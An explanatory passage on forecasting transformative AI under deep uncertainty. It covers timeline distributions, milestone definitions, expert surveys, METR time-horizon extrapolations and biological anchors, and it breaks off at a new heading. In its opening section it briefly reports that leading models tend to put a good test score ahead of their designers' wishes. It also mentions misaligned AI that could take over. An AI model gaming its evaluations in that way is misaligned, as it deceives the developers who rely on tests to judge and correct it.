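# Forecasting and planning for transformative AI under deep uncertainty

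## Why planning for advanced AI involves deep uncertainty

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody has built it, and people who follow the field closely disagree about whether it is one year or several decades away. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, which may come before or after transformative AI. Governments, AI companies, charitable funders and researchers all rely on timelines, explicitly or implicitly, when they decide what to start now, because a law or a new research field may take years to have any effect.

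Much of this planning concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. A misaligned system can be very capable and still work towards something else. For example, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that leading models tend to put a good test score ahead of their designers' wishes. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for solving alignment, so a forecast of the date is also a forecast of how much time there is to solve it.

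### Reading a distribution of dates

A timeline is best expressed as a spread of probability over many years. Ord uses as an example a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo has since revised that forecast.

Kokotajlo assigned a probability to the milestone arriving in each year. The probabilities rose steeply to a peak in 2028, then declined slowly over a long tail of later years. Although 2028 was the single most likely year (the mode), he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then, because most of the probability lay in the tail. His median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

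Timelines tend to lean this way because arrival cannot come before today, while delay has no such limit. In a symmetrical bell curve the mode and the median coincide. Here they stood two years apart, and the average date would fall later still. (A forecaster who gives any weight to "never" has no average date at all.)

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the forecast. Quoting only the median is not much better, because Ord expects almost everyone who hears "four years" to understand something like three to five.

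### From known odds to deep uncertainty

A gambler at a fair European roulette wheel faces risk with known odds. The wheel has 37 slots, so the chance of a thirteen is 1 in 37, and a winning bet on it pays 35 times the stake. A €10 bet therefore loses about 27 cents on average, and the gambler can judge every other bet on the table the same way. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) uses roulette to explain the grid from which formal decision theory starts. The grid lists the available actions down the side and the possible states of the world along the top, and each cell contains the consequence of taking that action in that state. The orthodox rule is to assign a probability to each state and a value to each consequence, then pick the action with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities.

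Now suppose the gambler suspects that someone has tampered with the wheel, but does not know how. The gambler still knows the slots and the payouts, but not the odds. This is uncertainty in the ordinary sense, and decision theorists have rules for it, such as comparing actions by their worst outcomes or using a set of probabilities instead of one. As an illustration, if the chance of a thirteen could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the same €10 bet would on average lose €6.40 at the low end and gain €26 at the high end.

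These rules still assume a completed grid, but under deep uncertainty the grid itself is in dispute. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model of what causes what, the probabilities of the unknowns in that model, and the value of the possible outcomes. Helgeson's looser version adds which actions are available. Climate adaptation is the usual example, but AI also fits every part of the definition.

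Forecasts of advanced AI are uncertain partly because researchers disagree about what drives progress. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when human-level AI would arrive from the growth of computing power, and her median fell in the early 2050s. Three years later, Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts. Forecasts in 2026 still depend on disputed assumptions like this one. Some use the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people "strongly disagree" about how much easier each doubling of the horizon should be than the last, and that the answer can vastly change the predictions. In *Misplaced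 panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus (2026) credits much of the recent improvement to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and checking tools. If he is right, spending more on bigger models may not continue the trend.

People who look at the same evidence still assign different probabilities to the same milestone. After a November 2026 report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through their analysis in *Quickly, There's No Time* and still put the probability below 50%. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, which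 Ord cites. The combined forecasts shortened by about 30% in a single year, and their 80% intervals still stretched from years to centuries.

**The value of outcomes.** In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin includes an automated economy that frees everyone from necessary labour among the hopes people attach to rapid progress. Ord's examples of civilisational upheaval include AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. These could be nearly the same event, valued differently. Industry and political leaders also disagree about what to do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Some of that disagreement may come from different probabilities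 and some from different values, but public statements rarely let anyone separate the two. People also use the same words for different outcomes. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people say "humanity no longer in control" when they mean extinction, and others when they mean a gradual loss of influence.

Ord thinks a planner could do a lot worse than blend the forecasts of three well-known people who disagree, and this seems right as a guard against overconfidence. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the blend doesn't settle the disagreement over values. It also obscures the causal stories behind the forecasts, which matter because a world where AI improves itself needs different preparations from one where progress stalls when the money runs out. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further and warns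 that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions under such conditions. He prefers to look for plans that hold up across many futures.

### Why the evidence stays thin

More research would narrow some of these disagreements, but only partly. Weather forecasters can check thousands of old forecasts against what happened, but transformative AI has never arrived, so nobody can count how often it follows a given test score or level of spending. Forecasters can reason from electricity or the Industrial Revolution instead, but their conclusions then depend mostly on which analogy they choose. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only hasty responses will be possible, so he rejects waiting for clarity as a policy.

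Test scores are a poor long-term measure of AI progress because the tests become too easy. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models, and once models solve nearly all of them, it can measure little further improvement. Scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), from the blog Second Thoughts, concludes that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for 2035 because nobody has yet built a benchmark that would challenge the AIs of that year.

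METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, partly addressed this difficulty with the time horizon, which puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. But models began to reach the top of that scale too. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with too few to set an upper limit. The apparent acceleration that spring could have been real or a statistical artefact.

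It is also unclear what such tasks measure, since they are self-contained and a computer can mark them. Witkin points out that they involve no other agents and that very few penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. He acknowledges as a limitation that he uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not released data of the same detail and quality.

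Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company before their November report. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, which is a reasonable concern but also suits Anthropic. Later that month OpenAI published richer data about itself and, as Mother Jones reports, found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. The two companies may really differ, but outsiders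 cannot check this without seeing Anthropic's evidence.

Finally, AI forecasts can change what they predict. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used their November estimate to argue for urgently pausing, or at least substantially slowing, work on the most advanced models. If companies or governments listen, 2027 may pass without the event. The estimate was made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and anyone who forgets this condition will wrongly count it as a failed forecast. Forecasts could also speed up development if rivals treat an early date as a reason to hurry.

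### Four kinds of planner

Lead time is the time between starting work and the work taking effect. Comparing it with a probability distribution over dates for an AI milestone gives the chance that the work will come too late. On Kokotajlo's earlier curve, a project due to take effect by the end of the current presidential term, in January 2029, had a 72% chance of doing so before the milestone, while a project that needed one more term had a 37% chance.

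Governments have some of the longest lead times. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to start later. A policy's consequences can take longer to appear than the policy took to pass. Ord suggests that American export controls on chips may have backfired by 2035, because they will have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own industry.

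A laboratory, here meaning a company that trains leading AI models, can act within months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A company on that schedule can apply a new safety procedure to its next model almost at once, but it cannot build a data centre or invent a new safety technique that quickly.

Funders can approve a grant in weeks and then wait a decade to see its results. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Individual researchers can choose slow options, such as a doctorate, a career change or a book, or faster ones, such as a short paper or a few months on someone else's project. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, including planning, the contract, writing,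 the publisher's delay and a year or more to reach readers.

Two planners can share a timeline and sensibly do different things. But Mowshowitz says no plan is good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback.

Forecasts in late 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century, and they do not all concern the same milestone. At the early end, Lifland and colleagues expect AI able to take over a leading company's research in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Early in the year, Astral Codex Ten placed the discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates left to those who expect current methods to fail. In August, Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was still 2038, though he would not rule out arrival within nine months. His 80% interval, published in 2026, runs from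 three to 100 years out. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work.

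## Choosing a milestone and a distribution of dates

A forecast date for advanced AI means little unless the forecaster defines the milestone. Many people use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which loosely means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. But forecasters use it for different events, and the choice of event can change the date by decades.

### The milestones in use

In *Broad timelines*, Ord defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned. He wants most plans to produce results before such AI arrives, because he expects its arrival to disrupt anything that comes to fruition later.

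The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's curve in the previous section is for roughly this milestone. A company could have an Automated Coder while the wider economy still looked much as it does today.

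AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work, such as laying bricks and nursing patients. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the milestone could be reached before AI replaces any workers. AI Impacts asks other respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

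The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, defines AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) as a system on sale to customers that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Because the definition covers every such occupation, a single one that is hard to automate could delay the date by years.

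Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit and update forecasts, has two well-known questions about when AI will arrive, each with a short checklist of tests. One is about "weakly general" AI. The other, about the first "general AI system", has harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine. Because the car test requires robotics, part of the gap between the two forecast dates reflects expected progress in robotics.

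### A vague deadline or a checkable event

When Ord posted his essay online, a reader objected that nobody could verify his threshold. The reader didn't know how to test whether AI "could take over", and expected people to argue about it for years, as they already do about AGI. Ord's example of mass permanent unemployability has the same problem, because it is unclear how to tell people who are permanently unemployable from those who are only unemployed. The reader also pointed out that Ord's examples are quite different events that could happen years apart.

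Ord agreed that his examples are vague and could happen at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would mark the deadline for solving alignment, or for pausing AI development, as well as they do. If a forecaster instead predicts when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, a planner still has to work out how that year relates to the deadline. The forecast may also depend on the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep for humans for reasons that matter little to whether AI could take over, such as the need for someone to be legally responsible or clients' desire for a personal relationship.

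That conversion can add a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a planner is certain that AI will be able to do remote work in 2032, but thinks the deadline could fall anywhere from two years before that to five years after it. The deadline could then be anywhere from 2030 to 2037. The range may be wider in practice. Ord thinks an AI that became superintelligent inside a data centre might need anything from six months to 20 years to gain the experience that senior jobs demand, depending on the job.

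The reader's standard seems right for scoring forecasts, and Ord's for making plans. A planner can meet both by forecasting a checkable event and recording the assumed gap between that event and the deadline. The planner can then see later whether the forecast or the assumed gap was wrong.

### How the question changes the answer

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports AI Impacts' latest survey results. The researchers answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the survey on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098.

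Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for automating all occupations should be no later than the date for outperforming people at all tasks. In the survey, it was 56 years later. According to the survey paper, it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates.

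The gap between the two milestones has narrowed over time. In the 2022 survey, the dates were about 2060 and 2164, more than a century apart. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported 2047 and 2116, a difference of 69 years. Researchers may be converging on a single picture of human-level AI, but the dates in this survey, 2042 and 2098, are still 56 years apart, so anyone who quotes the first should also quote the second.

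AI Impacts also asks about the date of the same milestone in two ways. In its fixed-probabilities framing, respondents name the year by which the milestone has a given chance of being reached, such as 50%. In its fixed-years framing, they are given a year and estimate the chance that the milestone will be reached by then. Someone with a settled distribution over dates would give consistent answers under both framings, but respondents' answers have tended to imply later dates under the fixed-years framing.

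Forecasters sometimes use the same name for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence". This shares the abbreviation HLMI with the AI Impacts milestone, but it only requires AI to beat humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as bricklaying. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an older poll, used "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The experts polled gave even odds of such AI arriving by about 2040 to 2050. Three dates for "HLMI" might therefore refer to three different milestones and come from three different groups of people.

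With a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on Cybernews's October 2026 online survey of 103 AI researchers. The survey described AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said that such a system exists, and another 24% expected one within two years. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to check how AGI is defined when a headline reports that researchers expect it by some year.

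The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem of verification by asking its panellists to estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The question then has a clear answer, but each forecast is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. In an earlier round, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. It reworded its report after a critic pointed out in November 2025 that these are different quantities. Panellists could all be sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

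### What forecasters expect

The table gives the most recent date available for each of the main forecasts. It lists the Institute's experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) separately.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median | Range and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | Could take over if misaligned; doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
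| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 | If it arrives before 2100 |
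| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | 1,580 researchers across the whole survey |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 | Same survey, separate question |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "general AI system" | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |

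The conditions in the last column can matter as much as the medians. The institute's typical expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the dates in the table apply only if it does. Multiplying the table's probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the panel's medians as if one person held them all. News reports that experts expect AGI "by 2050" leave out the condition.

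Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown need to be adjusted for the chance of one. In a hypothetical example, a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date. The overall chance is then 45%. A planner who uses 60% is implicitly assuming that nobody will slow development in response to the forecast.

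The AI Impacts survey is large but old. Its organisers emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals, and about 10% replied. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such places. Portfolio notes that the answers were more than 18 months old when published. The trend across rounds is still informative. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 round, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. It moved most between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT came out.

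Metaculus forecasts have moved further and less steadily. In a graph that Ord reproduces, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five in only five years. The fall later stopped. The personal newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reported that Metaculus's dates in February 2026 were February 2028 for weakly general AI and July 2033 for the harder question, which was then more than seven years off. By July, the first date was about six months later and the second about nine months earlier. The forecasters may have had good reasons for both changes, but a planner who rewrote a strategy after every such change would have little time to carry it out.

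### How broad the distribution should be

Ord's argument for a broad distribution starts from the fact that well-informed people who have thought hard about AI give very different dates. They draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields, which no single person can judge. Someone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that any of these peers sees things more clearly. Ord considers this unreasonable because peers turn out to be right about half the time.

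He adds that most forecasters are themselves unsure. Among the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. A reader of Ord's essay pointed out that even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, had an 80% interval of 2027 to 2195 for artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). His colleague Eli Lifland's interval was 2028 to 2165.

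Arrival could also take longer than recent progress suggests, for several specific reasons. Ord points out that AI keeps mastering new benchmarks, but nobody knows how many layers of ability remain. Spending on computing power cannot keep multiplying at the same rate. Recent gains have been largest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt and the model can practise millions of times. This method is harder to apply to work such as running a café, where an AI would need a great many real attempts and would lose money on them.

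Some of the spread in public AGI dates could come from people answering different questions, but forecasters also disagree when they answer the same one. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were very different. *Futures of Intelligence* therefore goes too far in attributing the variation "almost entirely" to people answering different questions.

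People who favour a narrower distribution usually think they have better evidence than the average expert. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. He had access to results from unreleased models, which most forecasters did not. One reader of Ord's essay gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Considering other experts' views made this reader's distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but the reader did not think those views should change the numbers by much.

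Recent evidence gives this side some support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that staff at leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that took seconds. The paper also notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, and that systems that do well on benchmarks do not always speed up real work. It concludes that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years.

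Most of this evidence concerns AI research, which is largely digital and easy to score. It could justify a fairly narrow range of dates for the Automated Coder while leaving a broad one for transformative AI, because nobody has observed the steps between them. The reader's 50% chance of automated AI research within five years is consistent with Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI over the same period, if transformative AI might arrive several years after AI research is automated.

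Insiders' claims to have better evidence also need some discounting. People who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to join AI companies, so staff would tend to predict early dates even if they had learned nothing from private results. The companies also benefit when investors believe that transformative AI is close. Outsiders cannot easily separate these effects from real knowledge. A fair compromise is to shift some probability towards the insiders' dates while keeping the long tail of later dates.

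### Combining forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is a mixture, which averages the forecasters' probabilities of arrival by a chosen date. If forecaster *i* gives probability *Fᵢ(t)* of arrival by year *t* and gets weight *wᵢ*, the combined probability is the sum of *wᵢFᵢ(t)*, with weights that add up to one. The table shows this for three invented forecasters with equal weights.

| Arrival by | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Equal mixture |
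|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 2035 | 70% | 45% | 15% | 43% |
| 2040 | 80% | 60% | 25% | 55% |
| 2060 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 73% |

The mixture reaches 50% in about 2038. Averaging the three medians (2030, about 2037 and 2060) gives 2042, because the 2060 median makes the average later. The AI Futures Project combines its survey answers by taking the median of everyone's medians, which here would be about 2037. Extreme answers have little effect on that result, but the method discards each person's views on early and late arrival. The mixture includes A's 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and C's 50% chance of no arrival before 2060, and a planner probably needs both.

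Averaging forecasts makes sense only if they are all about the same event. Metaculus's 2028 and AI Impacts's 2098 are forecasts for different events, so their average would not estimate the date of either.

There are good reasons to use equal weights. No forecaster has a track record of predicting transformative AI, and scores on short-run questions are only indirect evidence of skill at long-run ones. A planner who adjusts the weights by hand may end up with the answer they started with. Equal weights are also easy for outsiders to check, which helps when a government department has to defend its assumptions.

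The main argument against equal weights is that forecasters' opinions are not independent. Forecasters read the same posts and talk to each other, so ten people with early dates may have only two or three separate reasons between them. Choosing whom to include also has much the same effect as choosing weights. Suppose A, B and C put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 50%, 20% and 5%, which averages to 25%. Adding a fourth forecaster who shares C's view would lower the average to 20%. Giving A, B and C weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, because A seems better informed, would raise it to 36.5%.

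It seems sensible to start by giving equal weight to each distinct line of argument, rather than to each person, and then try other weights to see whether the plan changes. If the same plan looks best at 20% and at 36.5%, the planner doesn't need to settle the weights.

### What a single year hides

Ord thinks some of the dispute over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. His own forecast, for example, fits both one person's claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and another's claim that it will more likely take 10 or 20.

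A single year also doesn't show how a forecast should change as time passes without the milestone. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that his milestone would arrive during the current presidential term. If the term ends without it and he has learned nothing else in the meantime, the new probability of each remaining outcome is its old probability divided by 72%.

| Presidential term | Original chance | Chance if nothing arrives by January 2029 |
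|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 0% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | 33% |

The median would move from 2030 to early 2033 only because the forecaster had ruled out the years that had passed. To anyone who had heard just "2030", he would seem to have been wrong and to be making excuses. The milestone would also have become more likely to arrive in the next term, so this would be a bad time to relax.

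Many people took the *AI 2027* scenario for a sharp prediction, so Ord worries that if 2027 passes uneventfully, critics may dismiss everyone who discussed it, whatever probabilities they gave. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published the scenario in 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when they started writing.

Giving two dates with rough likelihoods is much safer than giving one. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading AI forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The first claim is easy to defend, but the second depends on which forecasters count as leading and what they are forecasting. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert gives the institute's version of AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

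## Deriving dates from trends and models

Surveys collect dates people already have in mind. A forecaster can instead calculate a date by choosing a quantity that has grown steadily, estimating how much of it the milestone requires, and extending the trend until it reaches that amount. Past data give at least a rough growth rate. The required amount is harder to estimate because nobody has seen the milestone, and all three of the best-known methods depend on a guess about that amount.

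### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tried to work out when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, uses biology to estimate the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train such a model, known as its training compute.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 32, so the brain has performed roughly 10²⁴ operations by then. Her lowest estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI started from that figure. Her highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, covered every nervous system in the history of evolution. Between them were one estimate based on the human genome and three for a neural network of roughly brain size, which differed in how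 long the network would have to work on a task before receiving feedback on its performance.

The other half of the calculation is what a developer can afford in a given year:

affordable compute = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Spending on training, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency all rise over time, and the forecast date is the year in which their product passes the computation needed to train transformative AI. Cotra weighted several biological estimates of that requirement, which produced a probability distribution over dates.

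Cotra's lowest and highest starting points differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the weight she gives each one matters a great deal. If affordable compute grew tenfold every four years (an invented rate), a requirement a thousand times larger would delay the date by 12 years. In 2022 she moved her median from the early 2050s to about 2040, partly because she had changed her mind about what the milestone required. She had come to think that a model trained on fairly short tasks, such as coding, might be enough to speed up AI research, a question that new measurements of the brain could not have settled.

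### The time horizon

Most recent calculations start from METR's time horizon. METR assembles computer tasks that take people anything from seconds to more than a day. As Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes them, they include machine-learning research problems, about 100 tasks in software, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and some quick exercises. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

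P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half, so *H* is the 50% horizon. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a model with a 12-hour horizon may itself work for only minutes on a 12-hour task.

On a logarithmic scale, horizons plotted against release dates fall roughly on a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. The doubling time depends on the period chosen. METR (2026) gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had split the older data by year and got about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. The doubling time also depends on the tasks. METR's figure since 2024 had been 109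 days until it replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Forecasters can therefore cite METR for doubling times from three to seven months.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans seem to affect the trend less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including the uncertainty in those estimates, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical workers, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. This is about 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the doubling time is four months.

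*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), makes extending the line harder to justify. Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and found that extra length adds almost no difficulty between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth measured over METR's shorter windows may be a one-time gain.

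METR considered this suite's estimates unreliable above about 16 hours because it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Todd puts the longest task at 30 hours. For these reasons, Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, does not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

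METR has since added longer tasks in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Working one extrapolation

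Suppose the milestone requires a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and the starting point is 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching the milestone then takes log₂(2,000/16), or about seven, doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time from April 2026 to the milestone.

A 50% chance of success is a low standard for work that nobody intends to redo. The horizon at 80% success is shorter. It equals the 50% horizon, *H*, divided by 4 to the power 1/β, so the size of the drop depends on how steep the curve is. METR's chart gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a much larger drop for Claude Opus 4.6, from 14 hours at 50% to one hour at 80%. Applying that ratio to a 50% horizon of 16 hours gives a starting point of about 1.1 hours.

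| Doubling time | 50% success, from 16 hours | 80% success, from 4 hours | 80% success, from 1.1 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (December 2027) | 26 months (June 2028) | 32 months (December 2028) |
| Four months | 28 months (August 2028) | 36 months (April 2029) | 43 months (November 2029) |
| 207 days | 47 months (March 2030) | 61 months (May 2031) | 74 months (June 2032) |

The dates range from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2032, and all assume that the trend continues and that nobody deliberately slows development. The two 80% columns also assume that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. Starting instead with a horizon of one 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and doubling it every 3.6 months, gives May 2028.

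The one-work-year requirement is a guess. If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring only one work-month would move the 50% date up to mid-2027, and requiring ten work-years would push it back to September 2029. Lifland and colleagues conceded in August that they didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### Curves that steepen

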